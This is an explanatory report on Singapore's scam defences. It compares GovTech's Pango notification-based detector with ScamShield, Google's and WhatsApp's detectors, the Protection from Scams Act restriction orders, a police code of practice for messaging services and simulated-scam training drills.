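People respond less to a warning each time they see it, which psychologists call habituation. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which the response to security warnings weakened by the second viewing and kept falling with each repetition. Attention recovered after a break.

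People also get used to warnings outside the laboratory. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed users for three weeks and found that they heeded standard warnings about app permissions less and less. The decline was much slower among users whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

Pango's alerts may be too rare to cause much habituation by themselves, since even a 1% false-positive rate might mean only a few false alerts a year. But phones show dozens of other notifications a day, and *The Fog of Warnings* reports that habituation to ordinary notifications can carry over to security warnings, even when people know the difference. Its three experiments also found that making warnings look different from ordinary notifications, or require a different action, reduced this effect. Pango's alerts should therefore not resemble everyday notifications, such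 as those about a parcel or a new follower.

A distinctive design can't make users trust the warnings. If 11 of a user's first 12 alerts are about real friends and employers, it is reasonable to dismiss the next one, and only fewer false alarms would change that. Some users may also misunderstand what a warning means. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) notes that researchers have suggested both habituation and misunderstanding as reasons people dismiss security notifications too often.

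### Does silence make people careless?

Users of a scam detector may assume a chat is safe if they get no alert. The study by Adnan and colleagues gives some support for this, as participants at least partly agreed with 84.8% of the detector's "Not Scam" verdicts, almost the same share as for its scam warnings. Pango, however, gives no alert whether it has found a chat harmless or couldn't read the messages at all.

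The difference matters most to someone who is already suspicious. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a recruiter is a scammer, and the detector's false-positive rate is 1%. How much should it reassure her if the detector gives no warning?

| What Pango could read | Share of such scams it would flag | Chance of a scam after no alert |
|---|---|---|
| All the recruiter's messages | 89% | 10% |
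| Only some, because the chat was often open | 50% | 34% |
| None, because the chat was muted | 0% | about 50% |

Even in the best case, the chance of fraud is one in ten, which is far too high to justify sending money. The user also can't easily tell which row applies to her.

False reassurance could cancel much of the app's benefit. In an invented example, 100 people receive scam messages, and 20 would fall for them without Pango. The app warns 60 of the 100, which cuts the victims in that group from 12 to 6. If silence made the other 40 people 50% more likely to fall for the scam, the victims in their group would rise from 8 to 12. The total would be 18, only 2 fewer than without the app. GovTech's advice about silence is as important as its advice about alerts, but users will see it only if they read the help page. It would be clearer if the app showed "not checked" for chats it knows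 it can't scan.

### What about victims who trust the scammer?

Victims made the payments themselves in 86% of scam reports in Singapore from January to September 2024, and these cases accounted for 94% of losses. Sun Xueling, then a minister of state for home affairs, gave these figures in the speech *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* (Sun, 2025).

Sun described two victims who refused to believe they were being deceived. A 64-year-old woman sent about S$400,000 over two years to a man who claimed to work on an oil rig and promised to marry her. She kept paying while her family and the police tried to dissuade her. A 33-year-old man put S$200,000 into a fake investment recommended by someone he met on a dating platform. After the banks and the police spoke to him, he tried to borrow more from his parents.

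A phone alert probably wouldn't have succeeded where police officers had failed, but it might have helped much earlier, before either victim had formed a relationship they wanted to defend.

Scammers can also prepare victims for the alert. Someone posing as a police officer could tell the victim that the phone will wrongly flag a "confidential investigation" and that they should tap "Mark as Safe". That tap would silence every later warning about the scammer. Later warnings can matter. In Adnan and colleagues' study, participants disagreed with 33 scam warnings, and in about seven of those cases they continued until the warnings became more obvious.

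The button has a good purpose, because users shouldn't get an alert every week if Pango keeps flagging their mother's messages. GovTech could reduce the risk by making the exemption expire, or by warning users again if a sender they marked as safe asks for money.

### When can the police stop a payment?

The Protection from Scams Act, in force since 1 July 2025, lets the police order banks to suspend a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit. The police must have reason to believe that the person will give money to a scammer, and the order must be necessary to protect that person. The government's policy is to use these orders only after attempts to persuade the person have failed.

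An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times, for a maximum of 180 days. The victim can apply for money for living expenses and appeal to the Commissioner of Police. Sun told Parliament that "we cannot handhold the victim indefinitely," and the order lapses after 180 days even if the victim still intends to pay.

The police have rarely used the power. In January 2025, Sun expected five to ten orders a month, but the Singapore Police Force had issued only 18 by the end of June 2026, a year after the law took effect. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) gives the status of the first 12 orders as of mid-February. Police had lifted one because the victim was no longer at risk, two had reached the 180-day limit, and nine were still in effect. Some victims evidently remain unconvinced for months, since each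 extension requires an officer to decide that persuasion needs more time.

In-person persuasion reaches many more people. The Singapore Police Force says it stopped 1,266 people in 2025 after financial institutions referred them over suspicious transfers. It estimates that this work averted S$72.2 million in losses, or about S$57,000 per person.

A Pango alert can't trigger any of this, because it stays on the phone. The police learn of a victim from a bank, a relative or another investigation.

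### Should Pango do more than warn?

The argument for only warning people rests on their right to make bad decisions with their own money and on the harm that mistakes cause. In *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa* (Poa, 2025), the opposition MP supported the 2025 law but stressed property rights. She proposed letting people opt out after a 30-day wait, an in-person request and compulsory counselling. Sun replied that the law already respected autonomy because orders were temporary and a last resort. Scammers could also coach victims into opting out, although Poa's safeguards would slow them down.

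The orders cover joint accounts, so they can also restrict a spouse who has done nothing wrong, and the banks couldn't exempt automatic bill payments without major changes to their systems. The government accepted these drawbacks for a handful of people whom officers had investigated. Pango bases its alerts on only a few messages, and most of those alerts may be false. If it blocked messages instead, a mistake could make someone miss a job offer or a relative's call for help, rather than just waste a minute.

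Supporters of stronger intervention argue that warnings fail the people who need them most, and that scams also affect relatives, who, as Sun pointed out, often support victims emotionally and financially. About 90% of respondents to the government's consultation backed the law, though they may not be typical of the public.

Delaying a payment is a reasonable compromise, because the bank can release the money if the suspicion proves wrong. The Singapore Police Force reports that the country's major retail banks already impose waiting periods on risky steps such as raising a transfer limit, and since October 2025 they have had rules to block or hold transfers that drain large sums from accounts with significant balances. Pango can't delay a payment itself, but it could let users choose a relative to notify when they dismiss a serious alert. The national pension fund already lets members name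 up to two people to receive copies of notices about important transactions. Pango would have to send a message off the phone saying that an alert had occurred, so users would need to opt in before a scammer had won their trust.

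## How does it differ from other scam defences?

Pango's main advantage over ScamShield is that it checks WhatsApp and Telegram chats automatically. Google and WhatsApp have detectors that are much more similar to Pango, and one of Google's also reads chat notifications on the phone. Google, which helped develop Pango, plans to extend that detector from its Pixel phones to many other Android brands, so Pango may soon have a close competitor.

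| Defence | What it reads | Where it runs | What it does on a match | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiScam Pango | SMS, WhatsApp and Telegram notifications | On the phone | Warns the user and gives reasons | People with Android 12 or later and 6 GB of memory |
| ScamShield | Callers' numbers, SMS from unknown numbers, anything the user submits | On the phone for SMS | Blocks calls; moves SMS to junk (iPhone) or warns (Android) | Android and iPhone users |
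| Scam Detection in Google Messages | SMS, MMS and RCS messages from non-contacts | On the phone, plus the cloud in an optional mode | Warns and offers to block and report | Android users in more than 20 countries |
| Google's detector for chat notifications | Notifications from many chat apps | On the phone | Labels the notification "Likely scam" | Pixel owners, with other brands to follow |
| Google's detector for calls | Speech in suspicious calls from non-contacts | On the phone | Warns by sound, vibration and text | Owners of certain Pixel and Samsung phones in some countries |
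| WhatsApp's Scam Alert | WhatsApp messages from non-contacts | On the phone | Warns inside the chat | Beta users who turn it on |
| Google Play Protect's fraud block | Permissions of apps from outside the Play store | On the phone, during installation | Stops the installation | Android users in Singapore, where the pilot began |

### How does ScamShield work?

GovTech's Open Government Products unit developed ScamShield with the police and the National Crime Prevention Council. According to GovTech's help page comparing it with Pango, ScamShield blocks calls and filters SMS from numbers already reported as scams.

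That is a simplification, because ScamShield also uses an algorithm on the phone to analyse the text of SMS messages from unknown numbers, according to its *Block and filter scams*. Either a listed number or suspicious text is enough to flag a message, according to its user guide, so a scammer who texts from a new number can still trigger a warning. Pango's advantage for SMS is that it links successive messages from the same sender, whereas ScamShield appears to judge each message separately.

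On WhatsApp and Telegram, ScamShield relies on users to submit suspicious messages, numbers or links. In 2026 it also began checking usernames, which is useful on Telegram because scammers there can hide their phone numbers. The fake recruiter's victim wouldn't use these checks while she trusted the recruiter, but many people do have doubts. About 76,000 people check for scams in the app each month, according to the Singapore Police Force. The ScamShield helpline gets around 500 calls a day, and 84% of its calls so far have come from people asking whether something was a scam.

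When ScamShield detects a scam SMS on an Android phone, it reports the message to the authorities without asking the user each time, while Pango sends a message only if the user submits a report.

When people share reports, one person's report can protect everyone else, which a detector on one phone can't do. Sharing also lets ScamShield use other agencies' data. In an undated update, Open Government Products reported a test of the link checker from SATIS, GovTech's system for finding scam websites. The SATIS checker caught over 90% of harmful links, compared with 70% for the checker ScamShield was using.

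### How close are Google's detectors to Pango?

Google's most established detector is built into its Messages app and is on by default. It checks SMS, MMS and RCS messages (RCS is a newer texting standard). If a user reports a conversation, Google and the phone company receive the sender's details and recent messages, so a reviewer gets some of the context that a single message reported through Pango would lack.

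The detector for chat notifications is much more like Pango. Android Authority reported that it arrived on Pixel phones in November 2025 and works with apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. It also shares some of Pango's weaknesses. It works only in English and gives no warning while the user is in the chat app, according to Google's *Protect yourself with spam & scam detection on your Pixel phone*.

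Google announced the extension to other brands on 14 October 2026, the day it described the Singapore project. *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features* (Simons, 2026) lists Honor, Motorola, OnePlus, Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi among the brands, but not Samsung, the largest maker of Android phones. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the extension was due later in 2026.

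Google's built-in detector is on by default, so people don't have to find an app and grant it permissions. This is a big practical advantage, because the people most at risk may never install an experimental government app. Google's detector also covers Signal, which Pango doesn't.

The strongest reason to use Pango is its training on local scams. Nobody has published a comparison with Google's own detector, so it is unclear how much that training helps. GovTech could find out by running both detectors on the same recent local scams and harmless chats. If Pango did clearly better, most people might benefit most from Google adding the Singapore training to its own detector.

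Google also handles mistaken alerts more cautiously than Pango. When a Pixel owner marks a message as "Not a scam", the phone stops checking that conversation only "for a while", whereas Pango's "Mark as Safe" button has no stated time limit.

### What did Google add in October 2026?

Google Messages now has an optional setting called Enhanced Protection, which had begun reaching users by 23 October, according to *Google Messages rolling out Enhanced Protection mode against spam and scams* (Li, 2026). Pango has a setting with the same name, but it runs on the phone, while Google's uses larger Gemini models in the cloud to assess conversations with unknown senders.

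Google says it encrypts this data and processes it in a protected part of its data centres that even Google can't access. A cloud model can be far larger than one on a phone, and very large models have produced the best results on long conversations. But using a cloud model means the text has to leave the phone, which the Singapore project set out to avoid.

Enhanced Protection also checks unfamiliar links before the user opens them, including links to new websites that aren't on any list yet. This check runs on the device but works only on recent high-end phones, such as the Pixel 10 or Galaxy S26.

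Other additions deal with scams that Pango can't detect from messages:

- **Verified bank calls.** When someone calls claiming to be from a participating bank, Android checks with the bank's app whether the bank really made the call. If it didn't, Android hangs up and alerts the user.
- **Screen sharing.** Android already hid login fields and payment screens in apps from anyone watching a shared screen. It now does the same for web pages in Chrome, on phones with Android 15 or later.
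- **Call forwarding.** Android stops apps from secretly forwarding the user's calls, which scammers do to intercept one-time passwords. This was due on Pixel and some other phones from early December.

The bank check is more reliable than any analysis of what the caller says, because the bank knows whether it made the call. Android can therefore safely end the call itself, whereas Pango has to leave an uncertain judgement to the user. Singapore's major retail banks have introduced a simpler version, in which the bank's app notifies customers when the bank calls them.

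Google's detector for ordinary scam calls may not be available in Singapore, even on a Pixel 9 or later. Google's *Use Scam Detection* lists 12 countries for the feature, and Singapore is not one of them.

### How does WhatsApp's Scam Alert work?

In August 2026, Meta published an engineering post about Scam Alert, an optional WhatsApp feature in limited beta. When a user turns it on, WhatsApp downloads a small model to the phone to check messages from people who aren't in the user's contacts. Meta trained the model on patterns in scam conversations that users had reported.

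If the model detects a likely scam, a warning that only the recipient can see appears in the chat. The recipient can block or report the sender, continue the conversation, or mark the chat as trusted, which stops further warnings there. Users who mark a chat as trusted can choose to send WhatsApp the last five messages they received, to help correct the model.

Because messages stay on the phone, it is hard for Meta to learn how well the warnings work. WhatsApp therefore collects counts of how many warnings appeared and how often users trusted the sender or blocked and reported them. If the share of users who trust the sender rises after an update, the new model may be raising more false alarms.

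Even these counts could be sensitive, since they could reveal that a particular person was talking to a scammer. Meta protects them in several steps:

1. The phone adds up its own counts, such as two warnings and one block in a day.
2. At a random time, it contacts a server with special hardware that keeps data unreadable even to the people who run the machine. The phone checks that the server is running the program Meta has published, and refuses to send anything if it isn't.
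3. The phone encrypts the counts and sends them through another company's relay, which removes the phone's internet address but can't read the contents.
4. The server combines counts from many phones and discards the individual ones. It suppresses any total with too few contributors and adds random noise to the rest.
5. WhatsApp receives only the noisy totals.

The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the published result. If the true total were 1,000, WhatsApp might receive 998 or 1,003, and nobody could tell from either number whether a particular user was included.

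Randomised response, in which each phone tosses a coin before answering, also gives differential privacy but needs much more noise. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 phones have shown a warning. The coin method's estimate would typically be off by nearly 90 phones. A server that added noise once, to the total, could give the same mathematical protection with a typical error of one or two, but users would have to trust the server's hardware. Meta acknowledges that such hardware isn't perfectly secure, which is one reason for the relay and the other safeguards.

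### Can users check what WhatsApp's model does?

A detector on the phone could become a surveillance tool if its developer secretly replaced the model. Meta makes this harder by recording a digital fingerprint of every version of the model in a public log before any phone receives it. Entries in the log can't be changed or deleted. Another company, Cloudflare, signs each version, and WhatsApp won't load a model whose signature or fingerprint doesn't match.

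Meta also can't quietly send a special model to one journalist or activist, because requests for the model don't identify the user and phones choose at random which experimental version to try. Meta publishes the weights too, so researchers can test whether the model flags anything other than scams. Users can turn on a log of what the model flagged on their own phone.

The design still has gaps. The checks are part of WhatsApp, so Meta could weaken them in an app update, although researchers could find the change by examining the app. Meta could also openly publish a model that detects something other than scams. People could discover this, but the log wouldn't prevent it. The safeguards also don't make the detector accurate, and Meta's post gives no recall or false-positive rate.

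Even so, Meta has described far more ways to check its claims than GovTech has for Pango. GovTech could keep a public log of models, as Meta describes, and publish Pango's weights without changing how Pango detects scams. Publishing the weights would help scammers test their messages, but they can already do that by installing the app.

### What can WhatsApp see that Pango can't?

WhatsApp has access to the whole chat, while Pango gets only what appears in notifications. A detector inside WhatsApp can check messages that arrive in a muted chat or while the user is reading the conversation. It can use the full text of long messages, and could use the user's replies as context. It doesn't need to keep a second copy of messages that the sender has deleted. It can also show the warning where the victim would type a reply.

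Scam Alert may not use all of this. Meta says it classifies incoming messages but doesn't explain how much of the earlier conversation the model receives.

An independent app also has advantages. Pango covers three channels, so it could still help if the fake recruiter started by SMS and then moved to Telegram, though it might not connect the two conversations, especially if she used a different number or name. GovTech can also respond to a new local scam without waiting for Meta to decide it matters.

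The biggest difference may be that Pango checks saved contacts, while ScamShield, Google Messages and Scam Alert skip them. A victim who saved the recruiter's number on day 2 would get no warning from the other three when the demand for a "processing fee" arrived on day 4. They would also miss a scammer who had taken over a friend's account.

Skipping contacts prevents many false alarms, because most harmless requests for money come from people the user knows. It also protects the privacy of friends and relatives.

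People can use Pango and Scam Alert together, and each may catch scams the other misses. But people who use both would also get both sets of false alarms. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chats, together they could flag up to 2%.

### How much does blocking risky apps help?

Google Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner, checks apps rather than messages. In February 2024, Google first tested a Play Protect feature in Singapore that blocks risky apps from outside the Play store. Google had found that over 95% of installations of the main types of fraud malware came from outside the store, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2024).

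The 3.3 million installation attempts that Siew says the block has stopped, on over 770,000 devices, don't show how much money it saved.

The number of blocked installation attempts isn't a count of victims. It averages more than four per device, and some people probably tried to install the same app repeatedly. The block is also based on an app's source and permissions, so some of the apps may have been harmless. If a scammer's app is blocked, the scammer can still try to persuade the victim to make a bank transfer.

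The savings depend heavily on how many blocked attempts would have led to a theft. If one in 1,000 would have cost someone S$10,000, the block saved S$33 million, but if it was one in 100,000, the block saved S$330,000. To estimate the real figure, Google would need to compare losses among similar people with and without the block. The gradual rollout in 2024 was a good opportunity to do this, but it is unclear whether Google did.

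Other large totals have the same problem. Google says Android protects people from over 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month, but this includes potential spam, much of which may be advertising. ScamShield alerts people to more than a million scams a year, including some they would have ignored anyway.

Play Protect also can't stop people from willingly sending money to scammers, which is how most victims in Singapore lose their money. Pango is aimed at those cases, so it complements Play Protect.

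### What must messaging services do?

In August 2026 the police issued a code of practice that requires messaging services to make scams harder to carry out. It applies to WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat, iMessage, FaceTime, Google Messages and Google Meet, according to Rajah & Tann's *SPF Issues New and Enhanced Codes of Practice*. The services had to meet the rules on impersonating the government by 30 September 2026 and have until 31 January 2027 to comply with most of the code.

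The Singapore Police Force's *Code of Practice for Online Messaging and Conferencing Services* (2026) includes several rules about strangers:

- An unknown account can't add someone to a group without that person's consent.
- Users can silence, filter or block messages and calls from people outside their contacts.
- The service has to provide information about unknown accounts, such as their age and country.
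- The service has to assess and act on users' scam reports within 24 hours.

The account information could help at a stage where Pango can't. If WhatsApp showed that the fake recruiter's account was nine days old and registered abroad, a job seeker might become suspicious on day 1. The consent rule should make it harder to pull people into fake investment groups, though it won't stop people from joining willingly after seeing an advertisement.

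Scammers can respond by buying or stealing older accounts. To limit this, the code also requires the owner's consent before someone logs in from a new device.

Services also have to detect suspected scams proactively, but the code doesn't tell them to scan private messages.

Under the law as it stood in August, a service that ignored an official order to fix a breach could be fined up to S$1 million. The government has proposed raising this to S$10 million and allowing financial penalties of the same size for the breach itself. Each service must also report every year on how well its measures work, including how many accounts it removed. The police would learn more if they also asked how many users lost money after receiving a warning.

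### Can practice protect people?

Open Government Products is also trying to prepare people before a scammer contacts them. Its Scam Vaccine sends volunteers realistic simulated scams by phone and WhatsApp without telling them when to expect one (Koh, 2026, *'Scam vaccines' built by GovTech unit aims to help Singapore residents*). An AI system plays the scammer and adapts to the volunteer's answers. The exercise stops if the volunteer seems too stressed, and ends with a report on the warning signs they caught or missed.

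The team bases its simulations on new scams reported through ScamShield. More than 700 people signed up between 20 September and 2 October 2026. A separate national exercise with automated calls had attracted about 5,000 participants by late August.

Practice can work on any phone, in any chat app and even face to face, which is a clear advantage over a detector. The Ugandan trial of an audio game is encouraging, but Scam Vaccine has a different format and audience. Its team is still working out how to measure whether it changes behaviour.

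Two people Koh interviewed raised sensible concerns. One worried that participants would become overconfident and fall for an unfamiliar scam. The other feared that her 80-year-old mother might mistake a real scam for a drill. Surprise makes the drills realistic, but participants who expect surprise drills may play along with a real scammer.

The simulations could also help GovTech test Pango. The team would know which conversations were scams, so if volunteers had the app installed, the team could count how many Pango flagged, and when. This would show whether notifications contain enough of a live conversation for the detector to work. It wouldn't measure false alarms, and simulated scams may be easier to detect than real ones.

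### Why does GovTech recommend ScamShield for most people?

ScamShield works on iPhones and Android phones, has more modest requirements than Pango and needs less access to private messages. It also blocks calls, which Pango can't do. ScamShield therefore gives broader protection to someone who installs only one of the apps, even though it misses most conversational scams on WhatsApp and Telegram.

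ScamShield's established features are also less likely to raise false alarms. A number that the police have linked to a scam is stronger evidence than the wording a detector judges. ScamShield has been downloaded over 1.61 million times, so even a small error rate would affect many people.

That is a good reason not to move Pango's detector into ScamShield yet. Suppose 500,000 people used the combined app, each had 30 conversations a month, and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. It would produce about 150,000 false alerts a month, compared with the roughly 85,000 scams a month that ScamShield currently alerts users to. People might start ignoring the reliable alerts too.

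GovTech says it may build some of Pango's features into ScamShield as they "mature", but it hasn't said how accurate they must be first. It could start with conversation analysis for SMS, which ScamShield can already read on Android, and add WhatsApp and Telegram later as a separate option.

If GovTech merged the two apps, it would also have to keep Pango's rule that users choose what to report. ScamShield's automatic reporting, if applied to WhatsApp and Telegram, could send part of a private chat to the authorities without the user choosing to share it. The combined app would then lose the privacy protection that justified analysing messages on the phone.

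iPhone owners would gain little from a merger at first, because Apple's restrictions on reading notifications would still apply. For Android users with a suitable phone, running both apps is a reasonable choice in the meantime.
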